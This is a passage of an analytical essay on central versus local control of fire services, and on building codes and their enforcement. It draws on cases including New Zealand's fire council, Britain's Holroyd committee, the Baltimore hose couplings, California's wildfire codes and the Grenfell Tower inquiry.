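Thirty-five of the 55 boards spent less than £1,000 a year, and the Inspector doubted that such small sums justified a separate authority. He preferred the system in the Australian states, where one board controlled all the brigades in a state's fire districts, because it made training, finance and the exchange of equipment easier. But he thought New Zealand would not accept such a large change, so he looked for a compromise between the Australian system and what he called the "extreme decentralization" of New Zealand law. The following year he proposed returning most brigades to the councils, under a central council on which the insurers would hold a majority.

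After the war, Parliament's Local Government Committee recommended a broader body, the National Fire Council. The newspaper article *Fire Protection* reported that it would include insurers, fire boards, municipalities, brigade members and government nominees. The Inspector of Fire Brigades' *Fire Brigades of the Dominion* (1946) describes how officials visited 134 of the 159 towns with brigades and then drafted a Bill to put the recommendation into law. The council would inspect and train brigades, approve their budgets, and keep reserve equipment for emergencies, but its powers over local bodies would be "strictly limited".

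Support for the Bill depended largely on who would pay. The small towns, which would receive new contributions, unanimously supported the principle. The union federation and the Municipal Association approved the draft with amendments. The insurers opposed it, mainly because of the proposed basis for their payments, and the fire boards feared losing status. The government dropped the Bill for the session.

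Early in 1946, forest fires around Taupo had already spread through scrubland that no local authority controlled and where no law allowed anyone to ban fires, a gap Stretton would have recognised. The fires destroyed some 30,000 acres of planted forest, and at the height of the emergency more than 2,500 men were fighting them. One crew left Wellington within half an hour of the call and reached Taupo at two the next morning, although nobody had made any arrangements in advance. So brigades were willing to help one another without a central council, but controlling the scrubland before it burned would have required a wider authority.

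In November 1947, a fire killed 41 people in Ballantyne's, a Christchurch department store, and the government appointed another inquiry, the Royal Commission (1948) under Sir Harold Johnston. The Press Association's *Better Fire Services* records the Crown's lawyer asking the commission for a national council to co-ordinate the brigades. The commissioners went further and wanted to scrap local control and put the whole service under three paid experts. R. Girling-Butcher, by then the Inspector, reported that they blamed "wholly decentralized control" more than individual officers. There was no system of officer training, and men usually rose by length of service within their own brigade.

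Parliament chose the council. Archway's catalogue entry *Fire Service Council* attributes this to fears of higher costs and of losing local control. The Inspector of Fire Brigades' *Fire Brigades of the Dominion* (1949) sets out the terms. The council had seven members, four of them representing the bodies that paid for the service. A town could now get money from the insurers without an independent board, because a committee of its local council could run the brigade. In the main fire districts, the government's share of the cost rose from 1.2% to 10%, while the local share fell from 49.4% to 40%. These terms met the municipalities' main complaints of 1937 while giving the centre more power than before.

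The council could order a local authority to improve its brigade, and the authority had to comply unless it persuaded a magistrate or an arbitrator that the order was unreasonable. New Zealand therefore put the burden of proof on the local authority, whereas Stretton's override clause required the centre to show that local policy was bad. New Zealand's approach makes it easier for the centre to act before a disaster has shown the need. The right of appeal also gave small towns some protection from expensive and unreasonable orders from Wellington.

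The compromise lasted about 25 years. New Zealand brought its urban brigades into a national service in 1976 and merged that service with the rural fire forces in 2017.

### Holroyd on a national fire service

British inquiries were less willing to take fire brigades away from councils. Neither the Royal Commission of 1923 nor the Riverdale Committee of 1936 proposed a national service, though the Riverdale Committee did propose joint boards.

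When the brigades returned to local government after the war, the *Fire Services Act 1947* let the Secretary of State set different efficiency standards for different kinds of locality. An authority that met its standard had met its legal duty on that matter, so it had little legal reason to do more. In a Commons exchange recorded in UK Parliament's *Fire Brigades Efficiency*, an MP asked how the government was making sure that councils kept up the quality of the wartime service. The reply cited the inspectors' visits and annual reports but did not compare results.

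In 1967 the government asked a committee under Sir Ronald Holroyd to reconsider the whole organisation of the fire service. In the Home Office's *Report of the Departmental Committee on the Fire Service* (1970), the committee saw many sound arguments for nationalisation. With a single chain of command, the government could draw fire areas around risks and roads instead of council boundaries. Central control of appointments, promotion and training would give every brigade common standards and make better use of skilled officers. A national service could buy equipment in bulk, and its central staff would collect the brigades' experience, carry out research and plan ahead.

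The committee nevertheless recommended local control, for four reasons.

The committee thought that brigades were no longer weak and poorly equipped, as they had been in 1941, because local authorities had kept most of the wartime improvements in methods and equipment. This is a good argument against repeating the 1941 takeover. But it also supports central control, because the national service had achieved in a few years what local discretion had failed to achieve in decades. The fairest reading is that a temporary takeover raised the standard and that councils were then able to maintain it.

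**Peacetime fires are mostly local.** The committee accepted the case for central direction in war, when the government intended to nationalise the service again, but thought that fire was a much more local matter in peacetime. Its survey of 336 fires in England and Wales between 1965 and 1968, each of which caused more than £100,000 of damage, supports this view. The first crews had arrived within ten minutes at 98% of them, and the committee concluded that more fire cover would make only a marginal difference to losses. A national command could therefore have done little to reduce those losses by sending crews faster. But bulk buying, research and common training are useful in peacetime too, so the local nature of fires is only a partial argument against central control.

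**Prevention depends on local contacts.** Fire officers have to work closely with the officials who enforce building regulations, and under local control those officials were of similar rank in the same council. Brigades also used the council's lawyers and administrators. The committee doubted that a national service could arrange this as cheaply or as well.

The committee weakened this argument with its own proposals. Where a council was too small to support a good brigade, it wanted to combine that council with others for fire services, and thought the necessary contacts would survive with "relatively little inconvenience". It also welcomed a plan for Scotland that made large regions responsible for fire services and smaller districts responsible for building control. If a fire officer can work with several councils, an officer of a national service based in the same town could probably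 work with them too. A national service might still have cost more to administer, but the committee gave no estimate.

**Local government was the normal pattern.** British councils ran many important public services under some central guidance, and the committee saw no good reason to treat fire differently. That argument puts the burden of proof on supporters of central control, but it doesn't show which system puts out fires better. The committee also found real local pride in the brigades, though it admitted that nobody could measure it. Pride matters most where brigades depend on unpaid volunteers, as most did in New Zealand, because volunteers who resent a new authority can leave. Full-time firefighters in a British city would probably have stayed even if they resented the change.

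Together, the four reasons show that peacetime Britain did not need to nationalise its fire brigades, but they are much weaker evidence that nationalisation would have made the service worse.

The committee was also critical of local control as it stood. It found three important defects:

- Many authorities were too small to support a sound brigade with specialist officers and proper training.
- Boundaries between counties and county boroughs cut through areas that needed a single plan for fire cover.
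- The central departments had too little power and too few staff to guide the brigades.

To deal with these defects, the committee recommended much of what supporters of nationalisation wanted, but it would have kept the brigades local. It proposed fewer and larger brigades, a stronger fire department in the Home Office, a central training school for recruits and a single examinations board for promotion. One member, Dr Macfarlane, dissented from the school and the board. The committee also recommended that the Secretary of State have the power to compel authorities to combine if other legislation did not produce large enough brigades.

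The committee insisted that it did not want to reduce the freedom of local fire authorities. That is hard to reconcile with compulsory mergers, which would end the independence of the smaller authorities. The merged authorities would have as much freedom as those they replaced, and would probably be better able to use it. Much of the merging came through the general reorganisation of local government in 1974.

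### Western Australia and the national commission of 2020

Australian inquiries have continued to revise this division of powers. In January 2016, a fire started by lightning near Waroona, Western Australia, killed two people and destroyed most of the town of Yarloop. The state appointed Euan Ferguson, a former chief of rural fire services in Victoria and South Australia, to investigate. At the time, local governments ran the volunteer bush fire brigades, a state department ran the career fire service, and another agency dealt with fire on public land.

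Western Australia already had a strong central department, the Department of Fire and Emergency Services. Ferguson proposed a Rural Fire Service with its own budget and chief officer, either as a separate body or as a distinct part of that department. He wanted a central body that specialised in rural fire and had most of its leaders in the regions. In 2018 the state government chose the smaller change and created a Rural Fire Division inside the department.

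After bushfires burned in several states at once in 2019–20, Australia's federal government appointed the Royal Commission into National Natural Disaster Arrangements, which made 80 recommendations in October 2020. The commission wanted the states to stay in charge of fighting fires, but it wanted the federal government to have the power to declare a national emergency and, in limited circumstances, to act without a state's request. It also proposed a national fleet of firefighting aircraft.

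Parliament passed a law on emergency declarations that December. A declaration makes it easier for federal ministers to use powers they already hold and to set aside some paperwork, but it does not put them in command of state fire crews. The government only "noted" the proposal for aircraft and left the main responsibility with the states. Sharing a fleet makes economic sense because large aircraft are expensive and a state may need them only occasionally, but sharing is harder when several states have fires in the same week.

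Victoria in 1944, New Zealand in 1949 and Australia in 2020 all strengthened central authority without giving it control of every crew. Governments seem more willing to accept common planning and emergency powers than to transfer a whole service to central control, although Britain did so in 1941 and New Zealand in 1976.

### How far to trust an inquiry

Inquiries work best when they trace how a particular failure happened. Stretton could show from the statutes that neither department felt free to clear the grass, and the Lands Secretary confirmed under questioning that his department did not enforce its licences. He had little reason to invent an admission that made his own department look bad.

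Other testimony is less reliable. Stretton wrote that much of the evidence he heard was false and little was wholly truthful. Timber workers feared for their jobs and young forest officers for their promotion. Some mill owners and forest officers praised one another although each knew the other had neglected fire precautions. Stretton sometimes sought the truth outside formal testimony, which may have made his conclusions more accurate but also makes them harder to check.

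Organised interests can also shape an inquiry through honest evidence. Almost everyone who gave evidence to Holroyd favoured local control, including the Home Office and the local authority associations. The associations and the chief fire officers also opposed any increase in central powers. These witnesses knew the service well, but many of them ran it and stood to lose from a change. Householders who wanted a better brigade had no comparable organisation to speak for them.

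A more basic difficulty is that most inquiries begin with a disaster. Suppose that 90 of a country's 100 districts divide control of fire among several bodies, and the other ten each have a single authority. If disaster strikes a tenth of the districts in each group, the country will hold ten inquiries, and nine will find divided control. Each of the nine could reasonably call it a cause, even though the risk was the same under both systems. To find out whether divided control is dangerous, someone would have to study the 81 divided districts where nothing happened.

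Holroyd's committee was unusual because no single disaster prompted it, but its survey of large fires had a similar weakness. Of 188 fires in premises where nobody was working at the time, only 19 were in premises with sprinklers or automatic detectors. Unless more than about a tenth of all such premises had this equipment, these figures don't suggest that it helped. The committee still had good reasons to recommend it, since most of these fires had burned unnoticed for more than 20 minutes.

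Counting recommendations also has limits. Australia's Bushfire and Natural Hazards Cooperative Research Centre built a database of major reviews and inquiries held since 2009. An analysis of 55 of them found 1,336 recommendations, about 24 each. Such a database can show which advice keeps coming back, but not whether governments ignored it, tried it without success, or carried it out and then faced a worse fire. The Victorian government accepted 66 of the 67 recommendations from the commission on the 2009 fires, but accepting a recommendation does not mean carrying it out.

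The most useful comparisons would follow similar districts under different systems, including districts that escaped disaster. Stretton came close to such a comparison when he reported that bush fires started less often and did less damage where volunteers had formed brigades, but he gave no figures. He drew on laws from other Australian states, New Zealand and the United States, but warned that a system that worked elsewhere was a safe guide for Victoria only if the climate, land, economy and society were fairly similar.

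## Setting common rules for buildings and equipment

Fire services need common rules because crews from different towns can help one another only if their equipment fits together, and because a building that burns easily endangers the buildings beside it. Some places adopted a common rule for hose couplings or buildings while similar places did not, which allows a comparison that most inquiries lack.

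### Hoses that did not fit the hydrants

On Sunday 7 February 1904, a fire started in a basement in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies from Washington came by train within a few hours, but their hoses would not screw on to Baltimore's hydrants. More companies followed from Philadelphia, New York and smaller places. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) reports that some of the visiting companies' hoses fitted and others did not. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings across seventy blocks.

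It is hard to say how much the mismatch added to the losses. Fifty-seven engines fought the fire and still took a long time to put it out, so it might have destroyed much of the district even without the mismatch.

The mismatch was partly deliberate. Manufacturers patented their hydrants and gave them different diameters and threads to keep competitors out. By 1904 there were about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country.

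The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) traces fire chiefs' efforts to agree on a common thread for hose couplings back to an 1873 convention in Baltimore. Their association chose a coupling with eight threads to the inch in 1875, and in 1878 it proposed a bill in Congress to penalise departments that ignored its standard. It switched to six threads in 1879, because coarser threads were harder to damage or clog with dirt, and to seven and a half in 1891. Few departments adopted any of these standards.

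A city had little reason to change its couplings first, because it would pay the whole cost and gain nothing until its neighbours used the same thread. Meanwhile, one shipping company's vessels had to carry five different connections to call at seven ports.

In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, chose seven and a half threads per inch as the standard for fire hose couplings. The Bureau of Standards thought six would have been stronger and more efficient. But most cities already used seven, seven and a half or eight, and a worker could recut many of those couplings without taking them off the hose. More than 70% of the couplings in use could be made to fit at little expense. The choice was sensible because a slightly weaker thread in most cities would help more crews than a stronger one in a few.

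St Louis changed more than 11,000 hydrant outlets at about $2.82 each, or about $31,000 in total. East St Louis, across the river, then did the same because it depended on St Louis for help in a large fire. When Springfield, Massachusetts, converted, three neighbouring cities followed. Small places had a much stronger reason to match the large city nearby than a large city had to match anyone. New York had an enormous stock of eight-thread couplings and still used eight threads in 2004. *A Guide to FDC Thread Standards in Different Jurisdictions*, published by the fire equipment supplier QRFS, notes that places around New York adopt the city's threads.

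By 1914, only 287 of some 8,000 American cities and towns met the national standard. Three years later, 897 cities had agreed to adopt it but only 390 were using it. Seck and Evans checked the 48 largest cities in 2004. Hydrants usually have small outlets for hoses and a large one that supplies a fire engine. Both sizes met the standard in 18 cities, only the hose outlets did in 22, only the large outlet did in three, and neither did in five.

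Fire engines commonly carry adaptors, so the lack of a common hydrant thread is less alarming than it sounds. Maryland crews near Washington needed them in 2004 because the capital's hydrants still had a non-standard large outlet. Adaptors give neighbouring crews most of the benefit of a common thread for little money, but a crew from farther away may not have the right one.

In the Oakland Hills fire of 1991, which killed 25 people and destroyed almost 2,450 houses, engines with standard couplings could not connect to Oakland's three-inch hydrant outlets. In 1914, the Bureau of Standards had listed Oakland among the places that used the standard coupling or could adapt to it, so the city had apparently lost some compatibility since then. Oakland replaced its hydrants after the fire. San Francisco still had its own sizes in 2004.

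A central authority could have ended the long wait for a common hose thread by setting one date for every town and helping with the cost. It would have needed to require one exact thread rather than set a minimum standard, because a town with a better thread than its neighbours is harder for their fire crews to help.

### Ballantyne's and the model by-laws

New Zealand had a similar gap between writing building rules and adopting them. Its Standards Institute drafted model by-laws, or local regulations, that councils could choose to adopt. One, available since 1944, covered egress, the ways out of a building. In 1945 Parliament's Local Government Committee recommended making the model by-laws mandatory nationwide. Christchurch had still not adopted the egress by-law when fire broke out in Ballantyne's department store in November 1947.

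The store occupied seven adjoining buildings, with large openings between them on the ground and first floors. Nothing protected the stairs and lifts from smoke, and the store had no sprinklers or automatic alarms. The fire started in a cellar, reached the first floor and spread along it very quickly, cutting off people on the floors above.

Christchurch's by-laws on construction dated from 1916 and 1930. They did not cover how close a building stood to others, what people used it for or how much combustible material it held. The Royal Commission on the fire heard 186 witnesses over 65 days, according to Christchurch City Libraries. It found that the council had held the power to bring in better rules since 1938 and must have known that many older buildings were dangerous. The commissioners could not explain why it had done nothing.

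They wanted the egress code, with some changes, to be compulsory for every building in New Zealand. They also asked the government to prepare a fire-prevention by-law within six months and to make every council adopt it within the next three.

A code that applied only to new buildings would not have covered existing stores like Ballantyne's. The commissioners accepted that many old buildings could not meet the full code, so they proposed applying its main principles wherever practicable. These included closing off openings between floors and restricting hazardous uses. If an owner could not comply fully, the authority could require alarms or sprinklers instead. Owners would also have to report defects in their buildings.

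The case for compulsion is strong here because Christchurch had both the legal power and a ready-made text for three years and used neither. Building rules protect customers and staff as well as neighbours, since the people who died were inside the store and shoppers cannot be expected to check the stairwells themselves.

Parliament later legislated on councils' adoption of the model code's provisions on fire and escape. A special conference also considered whether the building code needed changes to suit counties and small towns, so even supporters of a national code thought one text might not fit everywhere.

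### Private codes adopted by states

In the United States, the International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit, writes model building codes, and states or local governments decide whether to make them law. Several code-writing agencies combined after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, and the ICC released its single set of codes in 2000, according to AIR Worldwide's *Why Building Code Standards and Enforcement Matter*.

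This arrangement spares each state the cost of writing its own code, but it does not ensure that states keep up with new editions. *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, a Journalist's Resource article about a 2017 study, cites Massachusetts, whose code then followed the ICC's 2009 edition.

Wildfire codes vary even more. Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states diverse approaches to wildfire building codes* reports that Nevada has some statewide rules that local governments may exceed. Arizona, New Mexico, Idaho and Wyoming have no statewide wildfire code and leave the matter to local governments. Montana's local governments may ignore the state's wildfire code but may not add to it. Washington has a statewide code but is waiting for maps of wildfire risk before enforcing it, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah has building codes to prevent wildfires. What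 about other states?* (2026).

### California's wildfire codes

The Oakland Hills fire also led California to tighten its building rules. From 1995 the state required roofs on new homes in regulated areas to be more fire-resistant, and in 1997 it raised the standard again where the hazard was high. Since 2008, new homes in these areas have also needed fire-resistant walls, windows that can withstand fire for at least 20 minutes, and fine mesh over vents to keep out embers.

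The state set building rules directly wherever its own fire agency fought fires. Elsewhere, local governments could accept or reject the agency's maps of very high hazard zones and the building rules that came with them. By one count, 151 of 208 local governments either accepted them or said their existing rules were equally strong.

Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, used these differences to test whether the codes worked. They matched damage records from California's fire agency and from county assessors in several states with property records that showed when each home was built. Their data cover 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires between 2003 and 2020, in California, Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. The fires destroyed 39% of the homes.

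Baylis and Boomhower compared older and newer homes on the same street in the same fire, because newer homes might survive more often if they stand in safer places. They then checked whether newer homes also did better in places without a wildfire code, in case building methods had improved everywhere.

In the areas under direct state rules, a home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%. After allowing for changes in places without codes, the codes reduced this risk by an average of 13.1 points. In areas without a code, newer homes did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. These areas had relatively few homes, so their results are less precise. But the improvement in California began soon after the rules changed, so the codes are the most likely cause.

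Where local governments could choose whether to adopt the code, the average effect was 12.2 points, almost as large as under direct state control. The study is strong evidence that a compulsory code protects homes better than advice and incentives, but much weaker evidence that the state has to be the one to impose it. Most local governments accepted the rules once the state had drawn the maps and written the standards.

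Local governments that had a choice seem to have delayed adopting the rules more than they refused them. Under direct state rules, most of the improvement came in homes built between 1995 and 1999, while in the local-choice areas it was spread over about twelve years. Baylis and Boomhower had no complete list of which local governments had adopted the rules and when, so they could not measure the harm from waiting or show how homes fared in the towns that refused.

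### How far the benefit spreads

Baylis and Boomhower also measured how much a house endangers its neighbours. A home's risk of being destroyed in a wildfire rose by about 2 percentage points if one house within ten metres was built before the codes, and by about 3 if two or more were. Nearby houses built under the codes added almost no risk. The effect of older houses disappeared at 30 to 40 metres, which is about as far as fire scientists expect a burning house to threaten another directly.

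Owners receive most of the benefit of fire-resistant construction themselves. In Baylis and Boomhower's cost model, it lowers a home's own risk by 19.5 percentage points and that of each house within ten metres by 3.4. Neighbours receive about 15% of the total benefit when there is one house that close, and about 41% when there are four.

Even so, many owners don't protect their homes unless they have to. Baylis and Boomhower roughly estimate from inspection records that a third of owners would take these measures without a code. Some owners misjudge the danger, and some may expect insurance or public aid to cover their losses. So the case for requiring these measures rests on owners' mistakes as well as on harm to neighbours.

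The effect on neighbours fades so quickly with distance that nearly all of it stays within one town. A council could take it into account without the state's help, except for houses along the town's boundary. The state has a stronger reason to intervene because it pays for much of the firefighting. Baylis and Boomhower left savings on firefighting out of their calculation.

These figures come from the 2021 draft. The abstract of the published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), also reports that the codes made both the homes built under them and neighbouring homes more likely to survive.

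### A check from Florida's hurricanes

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes and exposed decades of poor construction in Florida. The state responded by adopting a statewide code, based on the ICC's models, which took full effect in the early 2000s. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance data to test whether the code had reduced wind damage.

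Simmons and colleagues compared losses on Florida homes built before and after 2000, accounting for the wind speeds and durations of 18 tropical storms and hurricanes. Their data ran from 2001 to 2010 and covered about an eighth of the state's homes, with 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion. *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) summarises the result as 53% less damage to homes built under the code. The reduction is 72% when the calculation also reflects that these homes had fewer claims.

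An early version of the study put the extra building cost at about $3,254 for an average new home. It found savings of $2.37 over 50 years for each extra dollar spent, while the published paper reports $6. The figure depends on the assumptions, but both estimates put the savings well above the extra cost.

Florida is a useful check on the California findings because the hazard and the data are so different, but its evidence is weaker. Simmons and colleagues used totals for whole postal areas, so they could not compare houses on the same street. They also had no group of similar new homes outside the code, and older houses may suffer more damage partly because they have aged. Baylis and Boomhower describe research on Florida's codes as conflicting, because a small study of homes in Hurricane Charley reached a different result. NAHB's *Results*, from the American home builders' association,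 gives the larger study some support. Its survey of 1,100 Florida homes found significantly less roof damage in those built after 1994, when South Florida introduced its first code after Andrew.

Building codes in Florida and California are slow to affect old buildings. The Miami Herald reported that about 69% of properties in the part of Florida struck by Hurricane Ian's winds in 2022 were built before 2000. Replacing the roof and outside walls of an existing California home would cost about $62,760, and Baylis and Boomhower found this worthwhile only where the wildfire hazard was extreme. New Zealand's commissioners had good reason to let owners of old buildings install alarms or sprinklers when full compliance was impossible.

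### What uniform rules cost

A common rule can save money in one place and waste it in another. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that meeting California's wildfire code adds $15,660 to the cost of a new home. For a home with no close neighbours, the code saves more than it costs only where the chance of a serious wildfire is at least 0.45% a year. With four close neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.27%. The annual chance is above 2% in several Californian postal areas but much lower in many parts of the state, so a single code for every new home would be poor value.

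California reduces this waste by applying its strictest rules only in hazard zones. Florida also has special provisions for Miami-Dade, Broward and the Florida Keys, which are especially exposed to hurricanes. Such distinctions depend on accurate knowledge of the hazard. In 2002 Florida exempted cities in its north-western Panhandle from some of the more expensive rules, partly because people thought violent hurricanes were less likely there. The storms of 2004 and 2005 proved this wrong (Simmons and Czajkowski, 2019), and the state ended the exemption in 2007.

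California updates its building codes every three years, and towns then adopt the new edition. A town that wants to move faster can normally add its own rules. But the Town of Fairfax's *2025 building code update* (2025) explains that a new state law bars most new local amendments to residential rules until June 2031. Fairfax could still renew additions similar to those it already had. The freeze gives builders more certainty, but it also limits what towns can try before the state acts.

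Slow revision is less of a problem for couplings. The thread specifications of 1905 were still the national standard in 2004, and frequent changes would have defeated their purpose.

People may treat minimum standards as targets. A builder competing on price has little reason to do more than the code requires, and a buyer may assume that a legal house is a safe one. The Cato Institute's *Do coastal building codes make stronger houses* raises a similar concern about federal flood rules, which may make people feel safe and encourage them to take risks. The concern is plausible, but the evidence from Florida is mixed. Some Panhandle cities improved their codes voluntarily after the storms of 2004 and 2005, while the exemption was still in force. The greatest improvement in the region's ratings for building codes and enforcement began only after the state withdrew the exemption.

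A national code can spread one mistake to every town that adopts it. Suppose 100 towns write their own codes, and each has a 5% chance of overlooking the same danger. If their mistakes are independent, about five towns will be exposed. If all 100 adopt one national code with the same chance of error, usually none will be exposed, but one time in twenty all of them will. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. England's defective national guidance on external walls before the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 was an example.

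A national body can probably afford better experts, so it should be less likely to make a mistake than a small town. It can also correct a mistake everywhere at once. But it may take longer to discover the mistake, because no place has different rules to compare against. Baylis and Boomhower could measure the effect of California's code only because other places did not have one.

### What local additions can fix

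Supporters of common standards can reply that the centre should set only minimum requirements. This works well for places that face unusual danger, as long as the state lets them add their own rules. It also lets a town act on new evidence before the next national revision, and other towns can see whether its idea works. Headwaters Economics adds that a statewide baseline can help places that lack the staff to develop a code themselves.

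A minimum standard doesn't help places where meeting it costs more than it saves. The central authority would have to set a lower minimum there, which requires good hazard maps and risks repeating Florida's mistake in the Panhandle. Allowing towns to exceed the minimum also doesn't give them a reason to do so. Christchurch could have adopted a better egress code at any time in the three years before Ballantyne's burned.

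Local additions to a common rule protect against an error in that rule only if they work in a different way. Suppose a national fire test wrongly passes a dangerous wall panel. A town that demands a higher score on the same test may still approve the panel. Requiring sprinklers would give the town a second safeguard that does not depend on the test.

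## Inspecting and enforcing before a fire

A fire rule does little good unless somebody checks that owners follow it and compels those who do not. The process has five steps: an authority writes a rule, an inspector visits, the inspector records a defect, an official with legal power orders the owner to fix it, and a court or licensing body penalises an owner who refuses. A failure at any step is enough to leave the danger in place. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five work only 59% of the time.

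Each step can fail under local or central control, though usually for different reasons.

| Step | How it can fail locally | How it can fail centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A council never adopts one, as in Christchurch | A mistake in national guidance misleads every inspector |
| Inspection | A small authority has too few trained staff | Applications wait in a queue at one national office |
| Finding | An inspector overlooks faults in a business he knows well | Reports reach headquarters and nobody connects them |
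| Order | A council hesitates to offend an employer or a paying customer | A department gives advice because it fears blame for a bad order |
| Penalty | Local officials think the law unreasonable | The only penalty is so severe that nobody uses it |

Some dangers escape inspection and enforcement because no rule covers them. Holroyd's committee, reporting to the Home Office, called firefighting "only a last resort" and thought that limiting losses depended mainly on prevention. But the number of building fires rose by 88% between 1957 and 1967, and over 70% of the increase was in homes and other private premises that fire-prevention law did not directly cover. Nearly 80% of fire deaths happened in private dwellings. The committee wanted to find ways to have wiring and fuel installations in homes inspected periodically.

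### Victoria's fire shelters

Dug-outs are shelters, usually cut into the ground, where people can wait while a forest fire passes over. After the fires of 1926, Victoria's Forests Commission considered making sawmillers build them for their workers, but its members disagreed and let the matter drop. From 1930 it required dug-outs at new mill sites in country it considered dangerous. After more fires in 1932, it took an engineer's advice and on 14 November ordered all sawmillers to build effective dug-outs close to their mills and send in the details.

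The Forests Commission never enforced the order for millers to build dug-outs. Stretton's Royal Commission found that for several years it only wrote to them, "strongly advising" and "urging" them to build. The millers would have had to pay for the shelters themselves, and many ignored the letters. In February 1937 a forester reported that the owner of the dirtiest mill in his district had refused to build a dug-out and would fight any attempt to make him. Even then, the Forests Commission did not threaten anyone with legal action.

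The Forests Commission's chairman told Stretton that its belief in dug-outs had been "intense", but that it had also worried people might suffocate in them. The Crown Solicitor, the government's lawyer, advised that the Commission would not be legally liable if they did. The Commission still worried, and the mill owners' objections made the risk harder to ignore. Its own lawyer accepted that it had been unwilling to act on its judgement, because the mill owners could have said "we told you so" after an accident. Officials in this position have a reason to give advice instead of orders, because they can expect blame for deaths in a shelter they insisted on, while the mill owner will probably be blamed for a missing shelter.

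In January 1939 the fires reached two neighbouring mills near Matlock. Fitzpatrick's had no dug-out, and a number of people burned to death there. Yelland's had one made of corrugated iron, above ground and surrounded by standing trees, and people there survived because they did not use it.

The district forest officer had inspected both mills before the fires. He was dissatisfied with the dug-out at Yelland's but did nothing, because he thought the Matlock country was safe. He told Stretton that officers generally ignored conditions they considered unreasonable. Stretton excused him because the Forests Commission had always expected its officers to use their discretion, and its polite letters had given them no reason to treat this order differently. The failure at Yelland's was therefore in enforcement, since the officer had recognised the defect but nobody ordered the owner to fix it. An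 inspector with a checklist might have done worse, by recording that Yelland's had a shelter without noticing the defect.

Other precautions failed in similar ways. The Forests Commission required a clearing two chains wide (about 40 metres) around sawmills, but it took "sawmill" to mean only the mill building. Workers' huts nearby had scrub growing against their walls. Officers also seldom forced millers to destroy treetops and waste wood, because they generally accepted inconvenience as an excuse.

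### Two departments in the same forest

How well the Forests Commission oversaw a mill also depended on who controlled the land. It controlled mills in reserved forests, which the state had set aside permanently. In protected forests, where it controlled the trees but not the grass, it said it had no power over mills because the Lands Department licensed their sites. Nobody controlled mills on private land.

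The Lands Department said it had always considered the Forests Commission responsible for preventing fires on all Crown land. Yet the commission could not stop the department from giving a grazing licence to someone known for lighting dangerous fires. Stretton was impatient with both sides' legal excuses, because either department could have removed the obstacle at once by giving its consent, but neither had tried to. He thought the real reason was that neither had the staff to do the work, which both mentioned only as a secondary point. The Lands Department did not appear at the inquiry until Stretton had publicly commented on its absence and invited it in writing.

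Separate enforcement could also create a hazard. Inspectors served notices on landholders to destroy weeds and vermin at times when burning was illegal and dangerous. The notices did not call for burning, but the Lands Department knew that many landholders would burn because it was the cheapest method.

Stretton suspected that the Forests Commission had done harm by taking on the protection of mill workers, because this might have kept out another authority that would have forced the millers to build proper shelters. This is speculation, since no other authority had offered, but a central body that issues an order without enforcing it can easily lead others to think someone is dealing with the problem.

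To make the penalty credible, Stretton proposed that a miller who persistently broke the safety rules should automatically lose his licence. If the responsible department failed to cancel it, the new State Fire Authority could direct the cancellation. The miller could appeal to a court, which could impose a fine or imprisonment instead. Stretton expected workers to help enforce the rules because they would lose their jobs if the mill closed. But the same fear had already made timber workers reluctant to speak at the inquiry, and it could also lead them to hide a breach. Letting a second authority act was probably the more useful part of his proposal.

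### What failed at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures by the companies that made and installed the materials and by nearly every public body meant to check them.

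The borough's building control department, which checked building work against the national regulations, did not properly examine the design or the choice of materials. Its surveyor was overworked, had too little training and did not understand the danger of the panels. The council still certified the completed work. The inquiry concluded that the department bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the building.

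Since the 1980s, builders in England had been able to hire a private inspector instead of using the council. Councils therefore had to compete for work, which gave them a reason to treat builders as customers. The inquiry concluded that private inspectors' interest in keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public. It criticised the National House Building Council, the largest private provider, for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

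Competition can make inspectors quicker and more helpful, but the builder chooses the inspector and does not have to live in the building, so a strict inspector may lose the next job to a lenient one. Competition's role in the failure at Grenfell is less clear, because the council itself inspected the tower, and its surveyor's workload and lack of training could explain much of what he missed. According to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, the inquiry asked for an independent panel to review competition and consider giving building control to a single national body. The inquiry did not recommend abolishing private inspection immediately.

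A national inspectorate would still have had to use the central department's guidance, which was defective. The guidance accepted a surface rating called Class 0 for the outside of tall buildings, although the small-scale tests behind that rating poorly predicted how a whole wall would burn. In a large-scale test for the government in 2001, panels like Grenfell's burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. In 2013, after a fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people, a coroner asked the department to review its guidance. The department had not published a revision when Grenfell burned four years later.

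The inquiry found that the government's drive to cut regulation had dominated the department's thinking so much that officials delayed or ignored matters affecting people's lives. The department had also left one fairly junior official in charge of the guidance without enough supervision, and he did not tell senior officials about serious risks he knew about. Victoria's Forests Commission had similarly reached a sound conclusion about a danger and then failed to act on it.

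Several hundred tall buildings in England had panels similar to Grenfell's, and many different inspectors had passed them. A better surveyor might have prevented the disaster at Grenfell, but poor work by one council cannot explain why so many other buildings passed. The inspectors all worked under the same weak guidance from the central department.

### The proposed single regulator

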